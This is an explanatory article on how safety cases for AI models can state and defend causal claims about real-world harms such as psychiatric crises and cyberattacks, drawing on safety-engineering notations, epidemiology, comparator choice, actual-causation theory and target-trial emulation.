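# Safety cases that argue causal claims about harms from AI models

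## Safety cases, causal claims and why randomised tests are often missing

A safety case is a written argument that sets out, step by step, why the evidence shows a system to be safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. The company that runs a reactor or builds an aircraft writes one before a major decision, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a regulator or board then decides. Developers of AI models have begun to write them too. Some of the harms attributed to these models, such as psychiatric crises, successful cyberattacks and job losses, happen out in the world, where they also have many other causes. A safety case about such a harm has to defend a causal claim that the model does, or does not, cause the harm. The methods for settling such claims come mostly from epidemiology and economics, not engineering.

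### Origins in nuclear power, oil and defence

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. The Windscale fire of 1957, in which a plutonium production pile burned for several hours, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in nuclear power. A licence condition still requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

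In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance long meant complying with design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach because rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. One of those accidents killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) records that the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 put into law some of the main recommendations of the public inquiry into the disaster.

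Aviation and defence also adopted the method, and Buhl and colleagues take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review warned that an argument starting from the conclusion "acceptably safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This danger is acute for claims about harm to people, because an author who has already decided on the answer can usually find a comparison that supports it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

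Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, grew from 2024. Writing for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet produce a full and correct one, and that even the wording of the top-level claim is an open problem. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), and in November it listed them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among processes it had introduced. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost the focus on how a system was developed. Aerospace engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, whereas AI developers tend to argue at release that they tested the model and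 found nothing bad.

### How the notations arrange an argument

Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) is the simpler of the two common notations. Adelard, the company that developed it, defines a claim in its guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument is the rule that connects what the author knows or assumes to the claim. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts a reader can trust.

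Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s and shows the same relations in a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives each element a shape. It also adds symbols for what a causal argument needs, especially assumptions. The example in the last column below is invented.

| Role | CAE | GSN | Example |
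| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the author wants to establish | Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Chatbot M does not raise the rate of psychiatric crises among adult users |
| The reasoning | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Comparison of users with similar non-users |
| The support | Evidence | Solution (circle) | Report of a study of hospital records |
| What the author takes as true without support | No basic element | Assumption (oval marked A) | No unrecorded difference between the groups explains the result |
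| Where the claim applies | No basic element | Context | Model version, country and period |

Two kinds of arrow join these shapes. One shows that an element supports another, and a goal may not support itself, even indirectly. The other links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, so in the example everything below the top claim depends on the groups being alike in ways the hospital records do not show. SCSC warns that documenting an argument in this notation does not make it true.

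One hypothetical safety case for cyber risk includes the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that it attaches evidence directly to this claim, with no argument in between. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) spells out one of the missing steps: no past novel attack caused a loss of more than $1bn in the seven days after its detection, so a novel attack with AI help will not do so either. This step relies on a causal assumption. The historical record comes largely from attackers who had no such model, so it is a guide to the future only if the model makes no great difference to what attackers can do, which is what the safety case needs to show.

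### What it means for a model to cause harm

Safety objectives for AI contain causal words. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, the top-level claim is that a system will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks". The illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues limits the probability of "causing" an event with 1,000 or more deaths to less than one in ten million a year. Both words imply a comparison with a world without the system.

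The causal effect of an exposure is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Here the exposure is contact with the model, specified by version, kind of use and amount. "Without it" also needs specifying, because the comparator might be no AI at all, a web search or an older model. For one person, Y(1) is the outcome with the exposure and Y(0) is the outcome under the comparator. Each outcome equals 1 if the person has a psychiatric crisis within the year and 0 if they don't. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

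Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for a year and has a crisis, so Y(1) = 1. Y(0) records whether she would have had a crisis that year without the chatbot. If Y(0) is 0, the chatbot caused the crisis, and if it is 1, she would have had one anyway. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because only one of them ever occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

With groups one can do better, because the aim is then only an average. The obvious move is to compare the crisis rate of users with that of non-users. That gap, however, has two parts:

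E[Y | users] − E[Y | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

E is the average over the group named after the bar. The first term on the right is the effect of the model on its users. The term in brackets is the gap that would exist even if nobody had used the model. It is there because people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may have been at higher or lower risk from the start.

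A confounder influences both the exposure and the harm, so the two can be correlated even when neither causes the other. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 heavy chatbot users have long-standing insomnia, compared with 2,000 of 10,000 non-users. Suppose also that 1% of people with insomnia and 0.1% of everyone else have a crisis in a given year, whether or not they use the chatbot. The users would then have 64 crises and the non-users 28, so the users' rate would be more than twice as high even though the chatbot caused none of the crises.

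Randomisation removes the bracketed term. If a coin toss decides which of the 20,000 people get the chatbot, each group will have about 4,000 people with insomnia and about 46 crises, and the gap nearly disappears. Randomisation also balances every other factor that was present beforehand, including unmeasured and unknown ones. Only chance differences remain, and researchers can estimate their likely size with ordinary statistics. The trial still gives only an average effect, so it cannot show which people had a crisis because of the chatbot.

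### Why a trial is often out of reach

Researchers run randomised trials of steps towards a harm, such as comparing how well novices perform a difficult task with and without a model. There are several obstacles to testing the harm itself this way, and they differ from harm to harm.

Rare harms require very large trials. If 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis each year and a chatbot doubles that rate, a trial needs about 235,000 people in each group, followed for a full year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. No trial could test a limit of one event in ten million years, as in the objective quoted above.

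Ethics rules out other randomised tests. No review board would let investigators assign vulnerable people to conversations that the investigators expect to cause psychosis. When criminals cause the harm, randomised tests are also impractical, because attackers do not enrol in studies, would not stay in their assigned group, and hide their results. An investigator who gave real attackers a capable model to see whether their attacks succeeded would be helping them commit crimes.

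Job losses and the decay of skills may also take years to appear, and the model under study will change in that time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on models owned by another company, which may change them without notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification. A three-year trial of a chatbot may average over several different products, and its result may not describe any product still on sale.

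Wide use of a model can make it hard to keep a comparison group that doesn't use it. Suppose investigators ask half the participants to avoid a model and 60% of them use it anyway, while everyone in the other half uses it. If the effect is much the same for everyone, the measured difference between the groups will be only 40% of that effect, and the trial will need roughly six times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone complied. Developers can more easily run randomised tests, because they can assign different versions of a model to their own users at random, so some of the evidence is probably missing because they chose not to collect it. But these tests compare one version with another, so they don't help with claims about the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

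People also affect one another, which complicates claims about jobs most. Suppose two translators have 50 commissions each, and one starts to use a model and takes ten commissions from the other. Comparing them now shows a gap of 20 commissions, 60 against 40, although the total amount of work has not changed. The simple definition of an effect assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else is exposed, but in a labour market it does. Investigators can reduce the problem somewhat by randomising whole towns or firms instead of individuals, but customers and employers still cross town boundaries, and there are far fewer towns than people.

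### What AI safety cases mean by a causal argument

People who have to defend a claim about harm without a trial can look to existing work on AI safety cases, but little of it explicitly uses causal arguments. Lee and colleagues screened several thousand records collected up to August 2025, kept 112 studies, and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence. They grouped the claims into three families: those that assert safety outright or relative to a comparator, those that hold only within operating limits, and those that rest on what the system cannot do. They grouped the evidence into seven families, from behavioural tests to formal proofs. One type of argument is labelled "causal/explanatory". By a count of the review's mapping, 13 of the 112 studies use such arguments explicitly, and the reviewers inferred them in four more.

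Causal arguments, as this taxonomy defines them, are less relevant here than their name suggests. They justify safety by identifying and removing the causes of a system's failures. In one kind, the claim is that fault-tolerant design keeps the system safe, for example by handing control to a human when a fault occurs. Another kind traces an observed failure to its root cause. In Lee and colleagues' example, a risk-management program keeps crashing after long use. Engineers suspect memory leaks, corrupted user data or overheating. They test each possibility, find the leaks and change the memory management, and the crashes stop.

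That is sound causal reasoning, but the outcome is a crash of the program. Engineers can also run the program again with and without the leak, under nearly identical conditions, and so come very close to seeing both Y(1) and Y(0). They cannot rerun a year of a person's life in the same way. The two questions can also have different answers. A chatbot may break its own rules in a conversation that does the user no harm, or work exactly as its developer intended and still leave some users worse off. A hospital that knows why a filter let a dangerous reply through still does not know whether people who receive such replies arrive in crisis more often than they otherwise would have.

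Comparative arguments, which hold that a system is no worse than a baseline, come closer to causal claims. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for them that involves defining the comparator and analysing "potential confounders". The same mapping includes only nine studies that make these arguments explicitly, and the reviewers complain that such claims often rely on a baseline without establishing how safe that baseline is.

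The pattern extends to their own case study, in which a government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o. The investigators ran both arrangements on the same 200 synthetic bids. Two humans disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and the model disagreed in 2.8%. Using the same bids for both pairs is a strength, because differences between bids can't explain the result. However, the test measured agreement between reviewers, not whether any supplier lost a contract unfairly, and two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The 5% acceptance threshold was also generous. In one place the paper applies it to the 2.8% itself instead of to the difference of −0.2 percentage points. As a limit on the difference, it would have passed a system whose reviewers disagreed in almost 8% of cases.

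The reviewers searched for work on AI, safety and structured argument and excluded general writing on AI ethics and governance, so they mostly missed studies of how AI affects people. The gap is therefore in how people write safety cases, and is little guide to how much evidence on AI harms exists. It is still wide, because the taxonomy gives no method for choosing a comparison group when people chose their own exposure, for checking whether early symptoms led people to the chatbot or chatbot use led to the symptoms, or for weighing a study of hospital records against a set of chat transcripts. Epidemiologists and economists have methods for each of these tasks, and safety engineers have a format that exposes every step to challenge. For now, anyone combining these methods with that format in a safety case for harms from AI models has to work without an established template.

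## Stating the causal claim and dividing it into sub-claims

The claim "Chatbot M causes psychiatric crises" is too vague to test. Taken literally, it is true if M has caused a single crisis, but most readers would take it to mean that M is dangerous for ordinary users. A developer and a critic can each cite a sound study and reach opposite conclusions, because the developer is thinking of people who ask for recipes and the critic is thinking of people who talk to M all night. Whoever writes a safety case can avoid this by specifying six things before looking at the evidence: the exposure, the comparator, the population, the outcome, the period and the size of the effect.

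### From a vague claim to a testable one

Medical journals also have to decide whether observational studies, in which investigators don't assign treatments, support causal conclusions. *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024) proposes six questions for making that decision. Researchers first name the alternatives they are comparing, the outcome, the population and the length of follow-up. They then specify the estimand, the quantity whose value would answer the causal question.

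We can rewrite the claim about M in the same way, using invented details. "Use" could mean asking for a recipe once a week or talking for four hours every night, so the exposure becomes "starting to use version 3 of M for personal conversation, for an hour or more a day". The comparator becomes "using no chatbot", with web search, friends and doctors still available. The population becomes "adults in England with no psychiatric admission in the previous two years". This population excludes the people most likely to have a crisis, so the claim won't cover them.

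"Crisis" could mean anything from a panic attack to a suicide attempt. Emergency psychiatric admissions are easier to count, although they miss people who never reach a hospital. The period becomes twelve months from the day a person starts using M. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo warn that the choice of starting point can affect whether an analysis is valid. Suppose investigators measured from the first day but counted as heavy users only people who had used M for an hour a day for three months. Someone who was admitted to hospital in the second week and stopped using M could not qualify as a heavy user, so M would look safer than it is.

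Only the size of the effect is left. A rise from 1 to 2 admissions per 10,000 people and a rise from 100 to 101 are the same difference in risk, but the first is a doubling and the second an increase of 1%. A ratio can help in judging whether M is the cause, but a board that wants to know how many people M would hurt needs the difference. If three million people use M this heavily, 1 extra admission per 10,000 comes to 300 a year. The full claim now reads:

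*Among adults in England with no psychiatric admission in the previous two years, starting to use version 3 of M for personal conversation for an hour or more a day, instead of using no chatbot, raises the risk of an emergency psychiatric admission within twelve months by at least 1 in 10,000.*

A safety case's author can check the wording of a causal claim by describing the randomised trial that would settle it. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) makes this the first of two steps, the second being to imitate the trial with existing data. If the safety case's author can't say what each group would be told to do, the wording isn't precise enough yet. "AI is making people unwell" fails this check because nobody could assign a participant to "AI".

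An author can also use precision to cheat. Each restriction makes the claim easier to defend, so a developer could keep excluding vulnerable users until the remaining safety claim was true but of little use. A reviewer should therefore compare the population in the claim with the people who actually use the product.

### Claims of harm, of no harm and of a safeguard's benefit

Let R1 be the risk with the model and R0 the risk under the comparator. Someone who claims that the model causes harm has to show that R1 − R0 is above zero, or above some stated size. Someone who claims that it does not has to show that R1 − R0 is below a margin, the largest added risk that the claim allows. Failing to establish the first claim does not establish the second. For example, if a study finds 1 extra admission per 10,000 users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 fewer to 4 more, it establishes neither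 that the model causes admissions nor that it adds fewer than 2 per 10,000.

A claim about a safeguard has a different comparator, the same model without the safeguard. Suppose the yearly risk is 10 admissions per 100,000 people with no chatbot, 30 with M, and 18 with M plus a filter for dangerous replies. The filter prevents 12 of the 20 admissions that M adds, or 60%, but the filtered model still adds 8. Showing that the filter works therefore does not show that the product is harmless, and if the margin is 5 extra admissions per 100,000 people, the claim of no harm is false.

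Engineers often measure a safeguard by the share of errors it catches. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls this share diagnostic coverage and argues that each class of error should have a required value. The share of harm prevented can be much smaller. Suppose 1,000 users would each get a dangerous reply without a filter. The filter blocks 900 of these replies, but half of the blocked users rephrase their message and get one anyway. 550 users still see a dangerous reply, so 90% coverage reduces exposure by only 45%. Admissions could fall by even less if the users who persist are the most unwell.

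### Choosing the comparator

The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds to what would exist under the comparator, so the same model's marginal risk can be large or small depending on the comparator. Suppose 1,000 unskilled attackers try to break into the networks of small firms each year. With no AI, 20 would succeed. With the rival models already on sale, 75 would succeed, and with M, 80 would. M therefore adds 60 successful attacks compared with no AI, which quadruples the total, but adds 5 compared with rival models, an increase of about 7%.

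Neither figure necessarily describes what would happen if the developer didn't release M. If 60% of the attackers would switch to a rival model and 40% would use no model, about 53 attacks would succeed (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20), and releasing M would add 27. A developer who reports 5 is assuming that every attacker would switch. Evidence on how many would switch could come from what users did during outages or after losing their accounts.

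There is a good argument for letting a developer take rival models into account, because the board decides only about M, and withholding M would prevent 27 attacks, not 60. Comparing M with no AI could even lead the board to reject a release that would reduce attacks. Suppose M had better safeguards, so that only 50 attackers would succeed with it, and that all the attackers would otherwise use rival models. If they all switched to M, its release would reduce the number of successful attacks from 75 to 50, but it would still add 30 compared with no AI.

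The problem with this argument is that every developer can make it. If three companies sell equally capable models and attackers switch freely between them, withdrawing any one model doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks. Each company can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and no safety case accounts for the 60 successful attacks a year that the three models add together.

Comparing each new model with the current market also allows risk to rise gradually. Suppose the limit is 10 extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and eight successive releases each add 9. All eight pass, and successful attacks rise from 20 to 92 per 1,000 attempts. Against a fixed comparator, such as the situation before the first release, the second model would have failed because it brought the increase to 18.

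Releasing M may also change the rival comparator. If rivals weaken their safeguards to compete with M, the 75 attacks that the developer treats as background are partly a result of M. The developer also usually knows less about rival models than about its own, and rivals can tighten their safeguards at any time.

The best solution is to report two figures, one against a fixed baseline without AI and one against a realistic estimate of what would happen without M. The second is the right one for deciding whether to release M, but it supports only a claim about the attacks M adds, such as "releasing M adds at most 30 successful attacks a year to those that would happen anyway", and not the claim that "M does not cause attacks". For the combined 60, someone has to write a case about all the models together, and a regulator is better placed to demand that than any single company.

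### When two models could each have caused the harm

In a single case, M may have caused the harm even if another model would have done the same. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that the usual legal test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. M's help fails this test if a rival model N would have helped the attacker anyway. But the test gives the wrong answer in some well-known cases. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, yet nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle.

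Halpern's definition lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we change the suspected cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make Billy's throw a cause.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build a definition of harm on this one. They give each outcome a utility u, a number for how good it is for the person, and set a default utility d. An event that leads to outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

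- u(o) < d, so the person ends up worse off than the default.
- The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused o rather than a better outcome.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

Most cases in which another model would have done the same resemble Suzy and Billy. Suppose an attacker asks M for working code, gets it and breaks into a firm. Had M refused, the attacker would have asked N, but N in fact supplied nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove M's answer, there is no attack. M's answer is therefore a cause on its own, and if the default is that the firm suffers no attack, the answer harmed the firm. Beckers and colleagues give a military example with the same structure, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. They think the drone harmed the refugees even though all of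 them would have died anyway.

The verdict changes if the attacker gets working code from both models and uses both pieces at once, when either would have been enough for the break-in. Halpern discusses the same structure with a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match. Removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so under his definition the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. By the same reasoning, the two models' answers together caused the harm to the firm, although each developer can correctly say that its model alone was not the cause.

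*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's measure of responsibility to the forest fire. Lightning and arson each get 1/2 when either alone would have been enough to start the fire, and each gets 1 when the fire needed both. If three models each supplied enough help for an attack, each would get 1/3. These scores reflect how many events would have to change to prevent the outcome. They are not shares of the damage, so multiplying a score by the number of attacks does not show what one developer added.

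The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started can turn the lightning from part of a cause into a full cause. He considers this desirable, because someone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. The argument in a safety case should therefore list its variables, so that a reviewer can challenge the selection.

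The default matters even more. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. On this account, the two sides disagree about the default. An AI developer could similarly set the default at the damage firms suffer from attackers who use rival models. An attack with M would then be no worse than the default, so by definition it would not be a harm. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the default and see this flexibility as an advantage. In a safety case it is a danger, because the party seeking approval would choose the default that determines whether an attack counts as a harm.

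The list of alternatives matters in the same way. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed for only two options, the fence or a worse crash, so the car harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option makes the harm strict. Similarly, if a developer considers only releasing M or leaving users to a worse rival, a reviewer can add a third option, such as releasing M with stricter refusals.

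This account is about responsibility for particular events. It assumes the causal structure is known, but in a psychiatric crisis nobody knows whether another chatbot would have had the same effect on the same woman. A board that wants to know how many crises or attacks a decision would prevent still needs the difference in rates.

### The argument tree for a claim of harm

Most arguments that a model causes harm start from a correlation. In *Jumping to a Conclusion* (2009), Walton and Gordon describe this pattern as an argumentation scheme, a common form of reasoning with questions that expose its weak points. The premise is that A and B are positively correlated, and the conclusion is that A causes B. A critic may ask whether the correlation exists, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor causes both. Walton and Gordon regard the inference as reasonable but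 defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it.

A safety case needs more branches than these three questions provide. The tree below is a reconstruction from the scheme and from epidemiological practice, and no standard for AI safety cases prescribes it. Its top claim is the long sentence about version 3 of M.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that supports it | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
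| Users have more admissions than the comparison group | Admission rates from hospital records | The argument has no starting point, although a real effect may be hidden |
| Chance does not explain the gap | Enough admissions, a narrow confidence interval, the same result in new data | The claim is unproven, and more data may rescue it |
| Mismeasurement does not explain it | Usage logs instead of memory, and assessors who don't know who used M | The true gap may be larger, smaller or absent |
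| Confounding, selection and reverse causation do not explain it | Similar groups, dated records of use and symptoms, checks on outcomes that M cannot affect | The gap is real, but M may not be its cause |
| A pathway leads from use to admission | Transcripts, and experiments on steps towards a crisis | The claim is weaker but can survive |
| The result carries over to the deployed model and its users | Tests of both versions, and data on who uses M | The claim holds only for the version and people in the study |

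When there are few cases, chance is a plausible explanation for a difference between groups. Suppose a group of users has 6 admissions and a comparison group of equal size has 3. If M had no effect, the users would still have at least 6 of the 9 admissions about a quarter of the time. With 60 and 30 admissions the ratio is the same, but chance would produce an excess that large only about once in a thousand tries. These calculations account only for random variation. Battersby and Bailin point out that few medical studies meet the random-sampling conditions behind the usual statistical methods, so researchers have to support the credibility of their results with argument as well as calculation.

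Measurement errors can make M look more or less harmful than it is. If doctors ask about chatbots only when a patient has delusions, M will appear linked to delusions in the records even if it has no effect. If people simply misremember how much they used M, some users will be counted as non-users and vice versa, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose the true rates are 20 admissions per 10,000 for users and 10 for non-users, and a fifth of each group belongs in the other. The measured rates will be 18 and 12, so a doubling will look like a 50% increase. When a study reports harm, this second kind of error usually means the real effect is larger than reported.

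Confounding, selection and reverse causation share a branch because all three can produce a real gap that M did not cause. Insomnia was the confounder in the last section's example. Selection occurs when people's use and health both affect whether they enter a study, as they would if investigators recruited through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. An example of reverse causation is someone in the early stages of mania who stops sleeping and talks to M through the night. Each needs its own evidence. For example, dated records can show that symptoms came before heavy use, but they can't reveal an unrecorded difference between the groups.

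The pathway sub-claim differs from the others because the causal claim can be supported without it. If a well-run study found more admissions among people who got M by lottery, M would be the likely cause even if nobody could explain how. A demonstrated pathway matters much more when the groups differ in ways that investigators can't fully measure. But a pathway on its own proves little about rates, because M might reinforce some people's delusions and persuade an equal number of others to see a doctor.

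Developers can easily overlook the need to show that a study's result applies to the deployed product. For example, a study may correctly measure the effect of version 2 on American students, when the claim is about version 3 and adults in England. The developer then has to show that the two versions respond similarly to distressed users, and that the differences between the populations don't change the effect much. If it can't, the study doesn't support a decision about version 3, even if its finding about version 2 is correct.

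The argument therefore needs every branch except the pathway. If a reviewer gave each of these five a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. This is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that M causes harm, since M might still be dangerous if the study were flawed.

### How the tree changes for a claim of no harm

When the claim at the top of the tree changes from "causes" to "does not cause", the author also has to show that an added risk larger than the margin would have come to light. Walton and Gordon discuss the same step in arguments from ignorance, which infer that something is false because nobody has found evidence for it. In their example, the security service has investigated a man and found no sign that he is a foreign spy. The conclusion that he is not one depends on what they call a depth-of-search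 premise, that the search would probably have found something if he were. Even then the conclusion can be wrong, as the Soviet agent Kim Philby's long career in British intelligence shows.

How thoroughly a study can search for harm from M depends partly on how many users it includes. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a crisis each year without M, and M doubles that rate. A one-year study of 10,000 users would find two crises on average, but about 41% of the time it would find one or none. Finding only one is therefore poor evidence that M is safe. A study of a million users would find about 200 crises instead of 100, and would be very unlikely to miss the doubling.

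Errors that made a claim of harm cautious now make the developer's claim look better than it is. When poor records mix up the groups, a real gap between them looks smaller, which favours the developer. Confounding can hide an effect completely. In a reversed version of the insomnia example, 2,000 of 10,000 users have insomnia, compared with 6,000 of 10,000 non-users. The yearly risks are still 1% for people with insomnia and 0.1% for everyone else, before M doubles both for its users. The users will have 56 crises and the non-users 64, so the users look healthier even though M has doubled their risk.

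An average can also hide harm to a minority. If the risk falls by 1 in 10,000 for 95% of users and rises by 19 in 10,000 for the other 5%, the average effect is zero. The claim that M causes harm is true if M harms any one group. An author who claims that M is harmless has to state whether the claim covers every group that matters or just the average. If it covers every group, the author needs data on the vulnerable ones.

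The same asymmetry applies to pathways. One working pathway supports a claim of harm, but blocking one does little to support a claim of no harm if others remain open. To argue that there is no harm from pathways alone, the developer would need a complete list of them. Walton and Gordon describe a traveller who sees no flight from Vancouver to New York on an airport monitor and concludes that none exists. This is reasonable because the monitor lists every flight. A developer's list of ways in which M could hurt someone isn't guaranteed to be complete, so evidence of blocked pathways can support a study of rates but can't replace it.

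Walton and Gordon also connect bad arguments from ignorance with the burden of proof. In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy treated people as communists because nothing in their files disproved it. A developer who argues that M is safe because nobody has proved otherwise likewise shifts the burden, onto users and critics, when in a safety case the burden lies with whoever claims that the system is safe.

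If the claim is that a safeguard reduces harm, the safeguard is the exposure and the author has to show that harm falls. Confounding can make the safeguard look better or worse than it is. For example, if the developer turns on a filter only for accounts that already show signs of distress, those accounts may have more crises than others even though the filter helps. The carry-over branch also needs evidence that users don't take the same conversation to another product.

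### Other frameworks for checking the argument

Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo arrange their six questions in the order in which researchers carry out a study, whereas the tree is organized by the possible explanations of a result. Their questions cover the causal question, the estimand, the study design, the causal assumptions, how the data can answer the question in principle and in practice, and whether a causal interpretation is tenable. The tree leaves out what the data can answer in principle, which is what researchers could learn if every assumption held and they had unlimited data. For example, even a million hospital records can't give a rate for users of M if they show who was admitted but not who used M. The author should check whether the data could answer the causal question in principle before filling in any of the branches.

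Sometimes the data can only narrow the answer to a range. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users were admitted and another 20 dropped out of contact. The number of admissions is then between 10 and 30, and a larger study with the same share of dropouts would give an equally wide range for the admission rate. A claim of no harm can still succeed if the added risk would be below the margin even at the highest possible figure.

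Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo also accept that data alone can rarely verify causal assumptions, and that people have to judge them using background knowledge. In a safety case based on an observational study, the branch on confounding will therefore usually end in a stated assumption as well as evidence. Randomisation would shorten that branch, but the case would still need the others. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo note that a simple comparison of groups in a trial doesn't justify a causal conclusion if data collection was poor or many participants dropped out.

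They wrote because JAMA and many other journals reserved causal language for randomised trials. They objected that reporting only an "association" makes confounding hard to discuss, even though readers often want to know about causes. A safety case can evade the causal question in the same way. A developer might write that use of M "is not associated with" more admissions, knowing that the board will take this to mean that M doesn't cause them. If the developer states the causal claim openly, critics can challenge it directly.

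Walton's scheme is quicker to use, and a board member without statistical training can put its questions to a developer. The three questions in the 2009 paper don't cover reverse causation, mismeasurement or carry-over, although Walton and Gordon refer to a longer list of seven that Walton published in 1995. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for auditing arguments, connects such questions to formal tests. The question about a third factor becomes an audit of confounders, and the one about reverse causation becomes a test of causal direction. *TRACE* also includes a rule against double charging, so if a reviewer raises confounding in discussion and then finds the same problem in the analysis, it should count as one objection.

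Burton's model comes from safety engineering and describes how a system fails. Limits in the training data or design leave a weakness in the AI model, certain inputs turn that weakness into an error, and the error leads to an unsafe action if later checks don't catch it. For example, a self-driving car's pedestrian detection system may miss some pedestrians if its training images were unbalanced, and other sensors may or may not make up for it.

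The model requires four kinds of evidence: the measured failure rate λ, tests of particular weaknesses, checks that run during operation, and improvements to the design. The developer wants 1 − λ to reach an agreed minimum. Burton describes the step from test results to real performance as a "leap of faith" that the developer should make as small as possible. The test inputs also have to resemble those the system will receive in use, which is the carry-over problem in engineering terms.

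This evidence fits into the pathway branch, and into any claim about a safeguard. But it covers only the system's failure, and a chatbot's failure, unlike a car's, may be many steps removed from any harm. Suppose M would give a dangerous reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and a filter catches 90% of them. With 50 million conversations a week, about 500 dangerous replies still get through each week. Burton's methods can establish that number, but not how many admissions those replies cause.

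## Observational designs that stand in for a randomised trial

An investigator who can't randomly assign people to use a chatbot needs another way to estimate what would have happened to its users without it. Medical records and usage logs can help, if the investigator analyses them as though they came from a trial. A ban, an outage or an age limit can also help, because it changes who uses the chatbot for reasons that have little to do with any one user's health. Each of these designs relies on an assumption in place of random assignment.

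### Imitating a trial with existing records

Investigators can describe the randomised trial that would settle a claim, called the target trial, and then imitate it with existing records. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this method for AI and sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. They report no results. Their sketch also omits the comparator and the start of follow-up, so the right-hand column below shows one invented way to complete it.

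| Step | Proposal by Parikh and colleagues | One way to complete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, no earlier diagnosis of depression | Also no regular chatbot use in the past six months |
| Exposure groups | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-report and app logs | Starting to use a chatbot for five hours a week or more, against less than one hour |
| Start of follow-up | Not specified | The day a teenager qualifies and starts, or doesn't start |
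| Outcome | A score of 11 or more on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for teenagers, or a clinical diagnosis | The same, on the same dates for both groups |
| Confounders | Earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use, friendships | The same, recorded before follow-up starts |
| Analysis | Methods for an exposure that varies in amount and over time | Difference in 12-month risk |

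The eligibility rule excludes anyone with an earlier diagnosis of depression, so that the study counts only new cases. It also excludes existing users, because including them can hide a real effect. Suppose 10,000 teenagers start using a chatbot, 200 of them become depressed in the first month and quit, and the rest then do as well as non-users. A study that enrols only people who have used the chatbot for six months will miss all 200 and find no harm.

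In a randomised trial, a participant qualifies, joins a group and enters follow-up on the same day. An emulation has to make these three events coincide. In the earlier example, people counted as heavy users only after three months of use, but investigators began follow-up on the first day. If crises occurred evenly through the year, the analysis would miss a quarter of the crises among heavy users.

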